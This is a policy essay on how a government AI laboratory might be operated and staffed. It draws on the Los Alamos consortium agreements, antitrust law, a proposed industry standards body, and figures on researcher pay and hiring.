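Los Alamos National Security won the competition to run Los Alamos. It was a limited liability company, which means its owners normally risk only the money they put in. Its four members were the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel, the nuclear manufacturer BWX Technologies and the construction company Washington Group. The company's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* split each member's stake into a right to take part in decisions and a right to income. A firm could therefore have a claim on the fee without much say in running the laboratory, and this was roughly the position of the two smaller members.

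An executive committee of six made most of the decisions. The university and Bechtel appointed three members each, and the university's chair could break ties. Some decisions, such as paying out profits, suing the government or spending money on lobbying, needed a unanimous vote. Five outside experts sat on the wider board, but they could only advise.

The university nominated the laboratory's director and Bechtel nominated the deputy, and each needed the other's consent. Either could demand, with written reasons, that a senior manager be removed for poor management, but not for scientific views. If they couldn't agree on an appointment, the head of Bechtel and the chair of the university's regents had 30 days to settle it before formal dispute resolution began.

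The company that ran the laboratory owned very little, and limited liability would have protected its parents from the government's claims, so each parent also had to guarantee the laboratory's performance. If the government called on one parent's guarantee, the others had to pay their part. When the company needed extra money to cover losses, the university owed 50%, Bechtel 30%, and BWX Technologies and the fourth parent 10% each.

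A different formula divided income between the university and Bechtel, then divided Bechtel's share among Bechtel and its two partners. All four could keep their other businesses without sharing the income from them.

The same four firms set up a company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, to run Livermore in September 2006. They brought in Battelle, a nonprofit that manages research laboratories, and four small businesses as subcontractors. Under its *Limited Liability Company Agreement*, the company deducted these subcontractors' earnings as an expense before the owners divided the rest.

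Triad National Security took over as the contractor running Los Alamos in 2018. Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University own Triad, and engineering companies such as Fluor support it (NNSA (2018)).

### Whether the consortia did better

The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. The Energy Department put the contract out to bid after a series of safety, security and financial problems, although some people at the laboratory thought critics had exaggerated them (APS News, 2006).

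The maximum fee under the new contract was roughly ten times what the university had earned on its own. Nextgov's *UC/Bechtel to manage Los Alamos* (2005) put the contract at up to $558 million over seven years, or almost $80 million a year. That must be the fee, because the laboratory cost far more to run. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, quotes a department estimate of $36.6 billion for the whole contract. If that covered the 20 years the contract could have lasted, the laboratory would have cost about $1.8 billion a year, and the maximum fee would have been over 4% of that. At the same rate, the maximum fee for an AI laboratory costing $5 billion a year would be about $220 million a year.

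The consortium did well in its early reviews, earning nearly 88% of its incentive fee for 2008 and a one-year extension, according to Bechtel (2008), which had an interest in reporting good results. But in 2014 the burst waste drum cost the consortium most of its fee, and its contract lasted just over 12 years of a possible 20. When the government chose Triad, Bryan (2018) still described Los Alamos as having security and safety problems.

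Bringing in industrial partners raised the fee but did not fix the kind of problems that had led the department to bring them in. It is harder to say that the partners caused any of those problems. Los Alamos handles plutonium, and accidents also happened there when the university ran it alone. The same four parent organizations kept running Livermore long after they lost Los Alamos, so their ownership structure can't be the whole explanation.

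Leone, in *Triad Takes Over at Los Alamos*, called the handover the end of a "decade-long experiment" in running the laboratory as a for-profit business. A University of California executive said that getting rid of the profit-seeking mindset was key to Triad's win, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win* (2018). The university was on the winning team, so it had an interest in saying this. But the NNSA replaced three commercial owners with nonprofits while keeping a company with several parents, which suggests that officials had less trouble with joint ownership than with the profit motive. They still used a financial incentive, since ProPublica's contract database lists Triad's contract as paying costs plus an award fee.

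### Rival AI companies as partners

The owners of the first Los Alamos consortium contributed different skills. The university supplied scientists, Bechtel ran the business side and building projects, and the other two knew about nuclear facilities and security. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do much the same work and sell to many of the same customers. A second or third AI company would add less new expertise than Bechtel did, and each would have much more to keep secret from its partners.

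If these three companies each owned a third of the contractor at the $5 billion laboratory, a 1% fee would give each of them only about $17 million a year. They would therefore need other reasons to join, such as goodwill or a wish to monitor each other.

| What the laboratory needs | What each company would probably offer | What it would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Use of finished models | Weights that a rival's staff could copy |
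| Training methods | Published or older methods | Recent methods that make training cheaper |
| Staff | Engineers on temporary assignment | The researchers designing its next model |
| Safety tests | Tests for cyber and biological dangers | Unflattering results about its own products |

The companies might not share more even if doing so would leave them all better off. In an invented example, three companies each have one secret method that would save any user $300 million a year, and being the only one with it brings in another $500 million. If nobody shares, each company gains $800 million from its own method. If all three share, each loses the $500 million but saves $300 million from each of the three methods, for a total of $900 million. But a company that kept its own secret while the other two shared would gain $1.4 billion, so any company in this position would be tempted to hold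 back.

The contract could limit access to companies that contribute, but a company could hand over last year's methods, since only it knows which ones are its best.

In 1987, 14 American chip makers formed Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, with the Defense Department paying about half the cost. The members were reluctant to reveal how they made their own chips, so Sematech moved toward improving the manufacturing equipment they all bought from outside suppliers, where they could cooperate without giving away secrets.

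AI companies could find similar common ground in security, testing and the software that keeps large clusters of chips running. They already share some of this work. Lockwood points out in *A critique of the call for public AI* that much of the industry's software is open source and managed by neutral foundations. PyTorch, a widely used tool for training models, is one example. A joint laboratory could build on such tools without asking any company to share its private code.

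Each company could protect its model's weights, the most valuable files, by running the model on its own machines inside the laboratory. Other people could send it questions but not copy the weights. Federal staff or a university partner would hold the government's data. This arrangement would work for using models but not for training a joint one, because the people training it have to know the training methods. The companies would probably agree to use only methods they no longer minded sharing, so a joint model would start out behind their own. Ring-fencing the staff would help a little, but it would have the drawbacks described earlier.

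Rivalry between the companies could make testing more thorough. Elon Musk proposed in September that competing companies test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Google's testers would have a strong reason to look hard for dangers in Anthropic's Claude. But three companies that test each other for years might also become lenient, so government testers would need to repeat some of the work.

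Two rules in the Los Alamos agreement would be dangerous in a similar agreement between AI companies. A majority of the executive committee, or the chair if the vote was tied, could approve contracts between the joint company and its own members, so three AI companies could take turns voting to buy each other's models. The same majority decided what the company would disclose to the government outside ordinary laboratory business, so the owners could vote to withhold an alarming test result. An AI laboratory's contract should require federal approval for purchases from the owners and let the director report dangers to the government without the owners' permission.

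A mixed team would be easier to run than a team of rivals. A university could hold the chair, an engineering company could run the site, and a single AI company could supply the models and some researchers. The Los Alamos agreement separated votes from income, which sets a precedent for paying the AI company a share of the fee without giving it a vote on testing.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some deals between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most joint research by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. A business that loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss.

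The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, softens antitrust law for joint research. Courts must weigh the benefits of any venture the act covers. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual loss, plus interest and costs. For example, if the Canadian AI company Cohere proved that a joint laboratory had illegally cost it $200 million, the owners would owe it about $200 million instead of $600 million. Notifying the agencies doesn't stop the government from suing to break up the venture.

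The act also doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs and marketing that the research doesn't require. Nor does it protect limits on the partners' other research, unless the venture needs them to protect its secrets or results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore agree on what to build at the government's laboratory, but the act wouldn't protect a promise to slow down work in their own laboratories.

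The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on business collaborations in December 2024, and the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission now judge each case separately, according to The National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026). The guidelines, issued in 2000, said that the agencies generally wouldn't challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The three companies would almost certainly have exceeded that share. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in AI Central, a newsletter critical of the companies.

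The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, under the supervision of the antitrust authorities, and gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. At a government laboratory, the officials who would have to supervise the agreement would already be involved. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a special waiver suggests.

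### The standards body and the cartel charge

That debate began with a proposal for a joint testing body rather than a joint laboratory. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American body to test the most powerful models before release, probably funded mostly by the industry (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing one when Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

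Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies didn't need one just to talk about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said his personal view was that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

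By late September the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to press reports that *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises without verifying. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its rules. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it when a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. The reports don't explain how the new body would enforce its standards.

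Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he has a commercial reason to object, but part of the charge is sound. AI Central points out that a company that helps to set a testing threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. A joint slowdown would also limit output, as cartels do, even if the companies meant to prevent a disaster. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover such a slowdown, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging".

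A jointly operated laboratory is much less open to this charge. It would work for one customer, which would own the results and could attend the meetings, and it wouldn't bind Cohere or any other outsider. The charge would be stronger if the laboratory wrote tests that every developer had to pass, because the companies running it would then be setting rules for their competitors. This is another reason not to give the operator that work.

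Antitrust officials haven't decided how to treat safety collaborations. A senior American enforcer said the agencies needed to hear more before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated rollout of new models needed special protection.

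### One supplier or several

Since 2005 the government has held two competitions for Los Alamos, and the University of California has been on the winning team both times. The joint structure let officials drop Bechtel in 2018 and keep a partner that had been there since the laboratory began. An AI consortium could give them the same choice. If OpenAI and Google ran a laboratory together and the government had a dispute with OpenAI, Google would already have staff with security clearances on the site. But the first Los Alamos agreement required every member's consent before a member could leave or join. Along with the other exit safeguards, an AI contract would have to let the government remove one member and keep the rest.

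Consortia can also reduce competition. The Los Alamos Study Group calculated that nine contractors received half of the Energy Department's spending in 2005. Four of them joined the winning team for Los Alamos, and a fifth, Lockheed Martin, led the losing team, so five of the department's largest contractors produced only two bids. Triad didn't bring in new contractors either. Battelle, one of its members, already helped manage five national laboratories when Triad won, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018).

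AI companies can afford to bid separately. The University of Texas system approved only about $4.5 million to compete for Los Alamos in 2018 (ExchangeMonitor). Officials could therefore forbid frontier companies from bidding jointly, compare their offers, and then choose which companies would work together.

If two of the five frontier companies ran the laboratory together, three would be left to compete for the next contract. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all joined, only Meta and xAI would remain, and the government would be negotiating with the leading firms as a group. Each company on its own knows that the government might turn to another, but co-owners could refuse the same work together. Belfield's allied partnership would eventually absorb the remaining private projects, leaving no outside company to hire.

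Two companies running the laboratory together would give the government most of the benefit of a joint arrangement, provided that they could still bid against each other for other work. Each additional company would make the laboratory harder to run and leave one fewer company that could replace the group.

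## Whether a government laboratory could be staffed without these companies

The government could avoid many of the problems of having frontier AI companies run its laboratories by hiring an operator that doesn't sell AI, as it does at most of its laboratories. But most people who have trained a frontier model work for those companies. Such an operator would have to hire those people, borrow them, or take on work that doesn't need them.

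### Who else could run it

Research contractors and universities know the most about operating contracts. Battelle, the nonprofit that helps manage several Energy Department laboratories, and the University of California could both handle an AI laboratory's site, payroll and security without much trouble, but neither has trained a model close to the frontier. The Bell System could take over Sandia in 1949 with only 14 of its own people because the rest of the staff were already there, but a new AI laboratory would start with few of the specialists it needed.

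An existing weapons laboratory would bring cleared staff, classified data and large computers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that laboratories such as Los Alamos already have significant AI programs, but those programs mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The government isn't planning to rely on the laboratories alone. The Department of Energy (2025) issued a request for information about a public-private consortium that would prepare the laboratories' scientific data and use it to develop "self-improving" AI models.

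A nonprofit could also build a laboratory around AI from the start. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trains models and publishes their weights, data and code, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models for science. The same year, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights trained on a public supercomputer. Neither group has matched the companies' best models, but both found people who could train a large model without a frontier company running the project.

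The government could also employ the researchers directly, without an operator. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, work this way.

### The proposed national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has the most developed plan for a non-commercial operator. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) called the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would develop tests and standards for AI models, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on which models or chips might need export controls. It could train small models for experiments but would mostly study models that others had trained.

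The plan has two versions, a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research center at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. CAISI would oversee the work and often exchange staff with the laboratory. The Federation suggests that a university or nonprofit could run the laboratory, and mentions nonprofits that specialise in measuring AI.

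Federal hiring rules don't bind an FFRDC, so the Federation argues that it can recruit from the same pool of people as industry. Its budget would still limit pay, though. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including offices and computers. The laboratory could afford a few dozen highly paid researchers if most of its staff earned ordinary salaries, and that many researchers might be enough for testing models.

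### What the companies pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in one quarter, mostly in stock (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*), or about $1.3 million per person a year. At that rate, the Software Engineering Institute's whole budget would pay for about 100 people. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

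| Group | Amount per person per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Just under $200,000 at most | Salary |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About $190,000 at most | Salary and technical allowance |
| Software Engineering Institute | About $186,000 on average | The whole budget divided by staff |
| Federal contractors | About $670,000 at most in 2025 | Pay the government will reimburse |
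| Anthropic | About $1.3 million on average | Personnel costs, including stock |
| OpenAI's British staff | About $3.1 million on average | Salary and stock |

The figure for OpenAI's British staff comes from company accounts for 2025, described in Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). It covers an average of 110 people, some of them in sales and marketing, so the researchers probably earn more. Infobae also reports that some of the industry's top researchers earn more than $10 million a year. The Federation estimates that even a new PhD often gets about twice the federal cap.

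A laboratory contractor can pay its staff more than the federal cap, but the government reimburses each person's pay only up to the contractor limit. An agency head can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The cost rules also generally bar reimbursement of pay whose value depends on a company's share price. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay in cash or raise private donations to add to salaries.

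Employees who resign also normally lose any stock options they cannot yet exercise. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, and holders could already exercise about $50.1 billion of them. The remainder averages about $9 million for each current employee, though early staff hold far more than recent hires.

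A public laboratory that replaced $9 million for each of 200 researchers would spend $1.8 billion. A testing laboratory couldn't afford that, but the same sum would add only about 3% to the cost of the $53 billion computing site described earlier. A government willing to buy the chips for a frontier laboratory could afford the people too. It would be much harder to persuade Congress to make public employees or contractors into multimillionaires.

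### Clearances, nationality and trade secrets

In recent years, Top Secret clearances have taken roughly eight months on average. This delay is a serious problem in AI, where a company may release several models in that time.

Clearances also exclude many of the best researchers, because applicants normally have to be American citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, but investigators may still take longer to clear applicants with family in China.

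The government could reduce the problem by splitting the laboratory. An unclassified site could train the general model with a mixed staff, and a small cleared team could adapt it to secret data. Much of the Federation's proposed testing wouldn't need classified information. Unlike the companies, universities and nonprofit research organisations can sponsor skilled-worker visas outside the yearly quota.

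Contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor are a smaller obstacle in the United States than in some other countries. California, where most of the companies are based, doesn't enforce them. Britain enforces them if the terms are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some departing staff there from joining competitors for up to a year.

Trade-secret law still applies in California. Researchers can take their general skills to a new employer, but not the old one's code, data or confidential methods. A company that lost a whole team to a public laboratory might sue. The main federal trade-secret law doesn't allow lawsuits over lawful activity by the government itself, so a laboratory staffed by government employees would be safer than one run by a nonprofit. The laboratory should have new staff write code from scratch and document how they developed it.

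### What public institutes have managed to hire

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 and soon had more than 100 technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist, and Jade Leung left OpenAI and became its chief technology officer. Companies and other governments also use Inspect, the free software the institute published for testing models. The institute and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024.

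The institute's budget has been about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. OpenAI spent nearly four times that much on salaries and stock for its 110 British employees in 2025. The institute has recruited a group of similar size, some of them from the same companies. The two groups may not be comparable, because the institute hires for testing and safety research and OpenAI's figure includes commercial staff. Still, the institute has hired good people while paying a tenth of the industry level.

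CAISI has stayed much smaller. The Federation blames federal hiring and funding rules, which slow recruitment and hold down pay. The center may also be less attractive to recruits because an administration can easily change it. The Biden administration created it as a safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and gave it different priorities. *H. R. 8516* (2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced in April, would write the center into law, which might reassure people who are considering leaving a secure job to join it.

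Neither institute has trained a frontier model, so their record is weak evidence about whether a public body could recruit a team to do that. Teams that train models also want huge amounts of computing power, which a testing institute doesn't need to offer.

### How many people a frontier model needs

A public laboratory would probably need between 200 and 500 people to train a frontier model, and most of them would have to be experienced. This range is a rough estimate based on published lists of contributors. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 people in its 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, and Meta named more than 500 in its report on Llama 3, though not everyone on such a list works on the model full time. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers at the end of 2024, when it had only about 940 employees, including those in sales, law and administration.

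AI systems may reduce the number of people needed. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are Anthropic's own figures, from a prospectus meant to sell shares, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's staff also grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, so the company has used AI to do more work rather than to employ fewer people.

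If AI did let 50 people do the work of 300, a public laboratory would need to hire fewer people, but they would be the ones every company wanted most. It would also need access to the AI that made them productive. The best research tools belong to the companies, whose terms generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. A laboratory that used Claude to help train its own frontier model would need Anthropic's permission, and might lose access in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

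A public laboratory that used a company's model to write its training code would also take a technical risk, because its own model might inherit faults that the laboratory's staff had never seen. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that an expert board limit what AI systems may do in research, and that human oversight increase as those systems speed up the work. A laboratory that followed this advice would need to keep more experts than the research seemed to require.

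Automation therefore makes a public laboratory easier to staff only if the laboratory has a strong model of its own. Otherwise the laboratory would depend on a company's model instead of a company's researchers, and officials might find that dependence harder to notice.

### Hiring a team, borrowing one, or starting from an open model

Hiring a whole team is the fastest way to get people who already work well together. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. That is about $9 million per employee, the same as the average value of an Anthropic employee's unvested options. A government could make a similar offer to a smaller developer without dealing with any of the leading companies. It would get a team and a model, though probably not the best team or the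 best model. The staff would be free to resign, and competitors would soon make them offers.

Borrowing staff is cheaper than hiring them because their employer can keep paying part of their salaries and they can keep their shares. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow people from universities, nonprofits and research centers for up to two years at a time, but not from ordinary companies. The Defense Department has a separate exchange program that does include companies, but it bars borrowed employees from seeing non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. An OpenAI engineer on loan therefore couldn't test an unreleased model from Anthropic.

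In 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, part-time officers in the Army Reserve. Part-time officers can advise on strategy or purchasing, but a laboratory needs full-time staff.

Seconded researchers are most useful when they teach the permanent staff. Anthropic promised in June to send staff to work beside federal testers, and they could teach the testers how to get the most out of its models. But a laboratory that borrowed its most important researchers would have the same conflicts of interest as one run by a company, and would lose much of its expertise when they left.

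Starting from an openly released model would require the fewest specialists. A university or Battelle could download the weights, run them on government machines and train the model further on the laboratory's data, perhaps with a few dozen experienced people. No company could switch the model off. However, it would be some way behind the best models, and the government would rely on a company or a foreign developer to release the next one.

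Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue for publicly run AI in *An Alternative to Regulation* and accept that it could build on private or open models. They warn that it risks becoming irrelevant if it can't compete with private options. That is a fair warning for a service that federal employees could compare with ChatGPT, but it matters less for a laboratory that simulates materials or tests other people's models, where its data and its scientists' expertise may count for more than having the latest model.

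Vincent and colleagues also argue that governments learn things from building AI that they can't learn by regulating it. Officials would learn a good deal about running and adapting AI by using an open model, but less about training it from the beginning. The government could add a modest program to train small models from scratch, as the Allen Institute does, so that some public employees or contractors knew how each stage worked.

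### Whether researchers would come for the mission

One reason to think researchers would come is that some senior ones, mentioned earlier, have looked for university jobs despite the lower pay. A public laboratory could also offer them problems and data that no university has. Very high pay doesn't always keep people. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary, cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

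The companies' success may even help a government laboratory recruit. Under Anthropic's filing, eligible employees may transfer up to 10% of their restricted holdings from the first day of trading and a further 35% after the 2026 annual results, according to IBTimes UK. People who no longer need a high salary can afford to take a public job. Amodei has worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep staff committed to the mission, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Anthropic also reportedly asks applicants how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. People who would accept that are the most likely to consider a public job.

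But those people already have employers that offer a mission. Anthropic and OpenAI tell their staff they are working for humanity, and also provide high pay, the newest models and far more computing power than a public laboratory is likely to have. A researcher who leaves one of them over safety can join another company or start one. Researchers at a laboratory that did mostly classified work would also lose the freedom to publish.

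Politics could also deter recruits. Some researchers who would be happy to test models for dangerous abilities wouldn't work on weapons or surveillance, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have made others wary of working for the government. A laboratory with a narrow civilian mission set out in law would be more likely to attract them than one whose purpose changed with each administration.

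The British institute makes it believable that a government could staff a laboratory for testing and safety research, where a public body can offer work that a company can't, such as judging every developer's models. There is no comparable evidence for a team that trains frontier models. A crisis could make such a team easier to recruit, as the war did for Los Alamos in 1943, but no private company was then offering physicists shares to do the same work.
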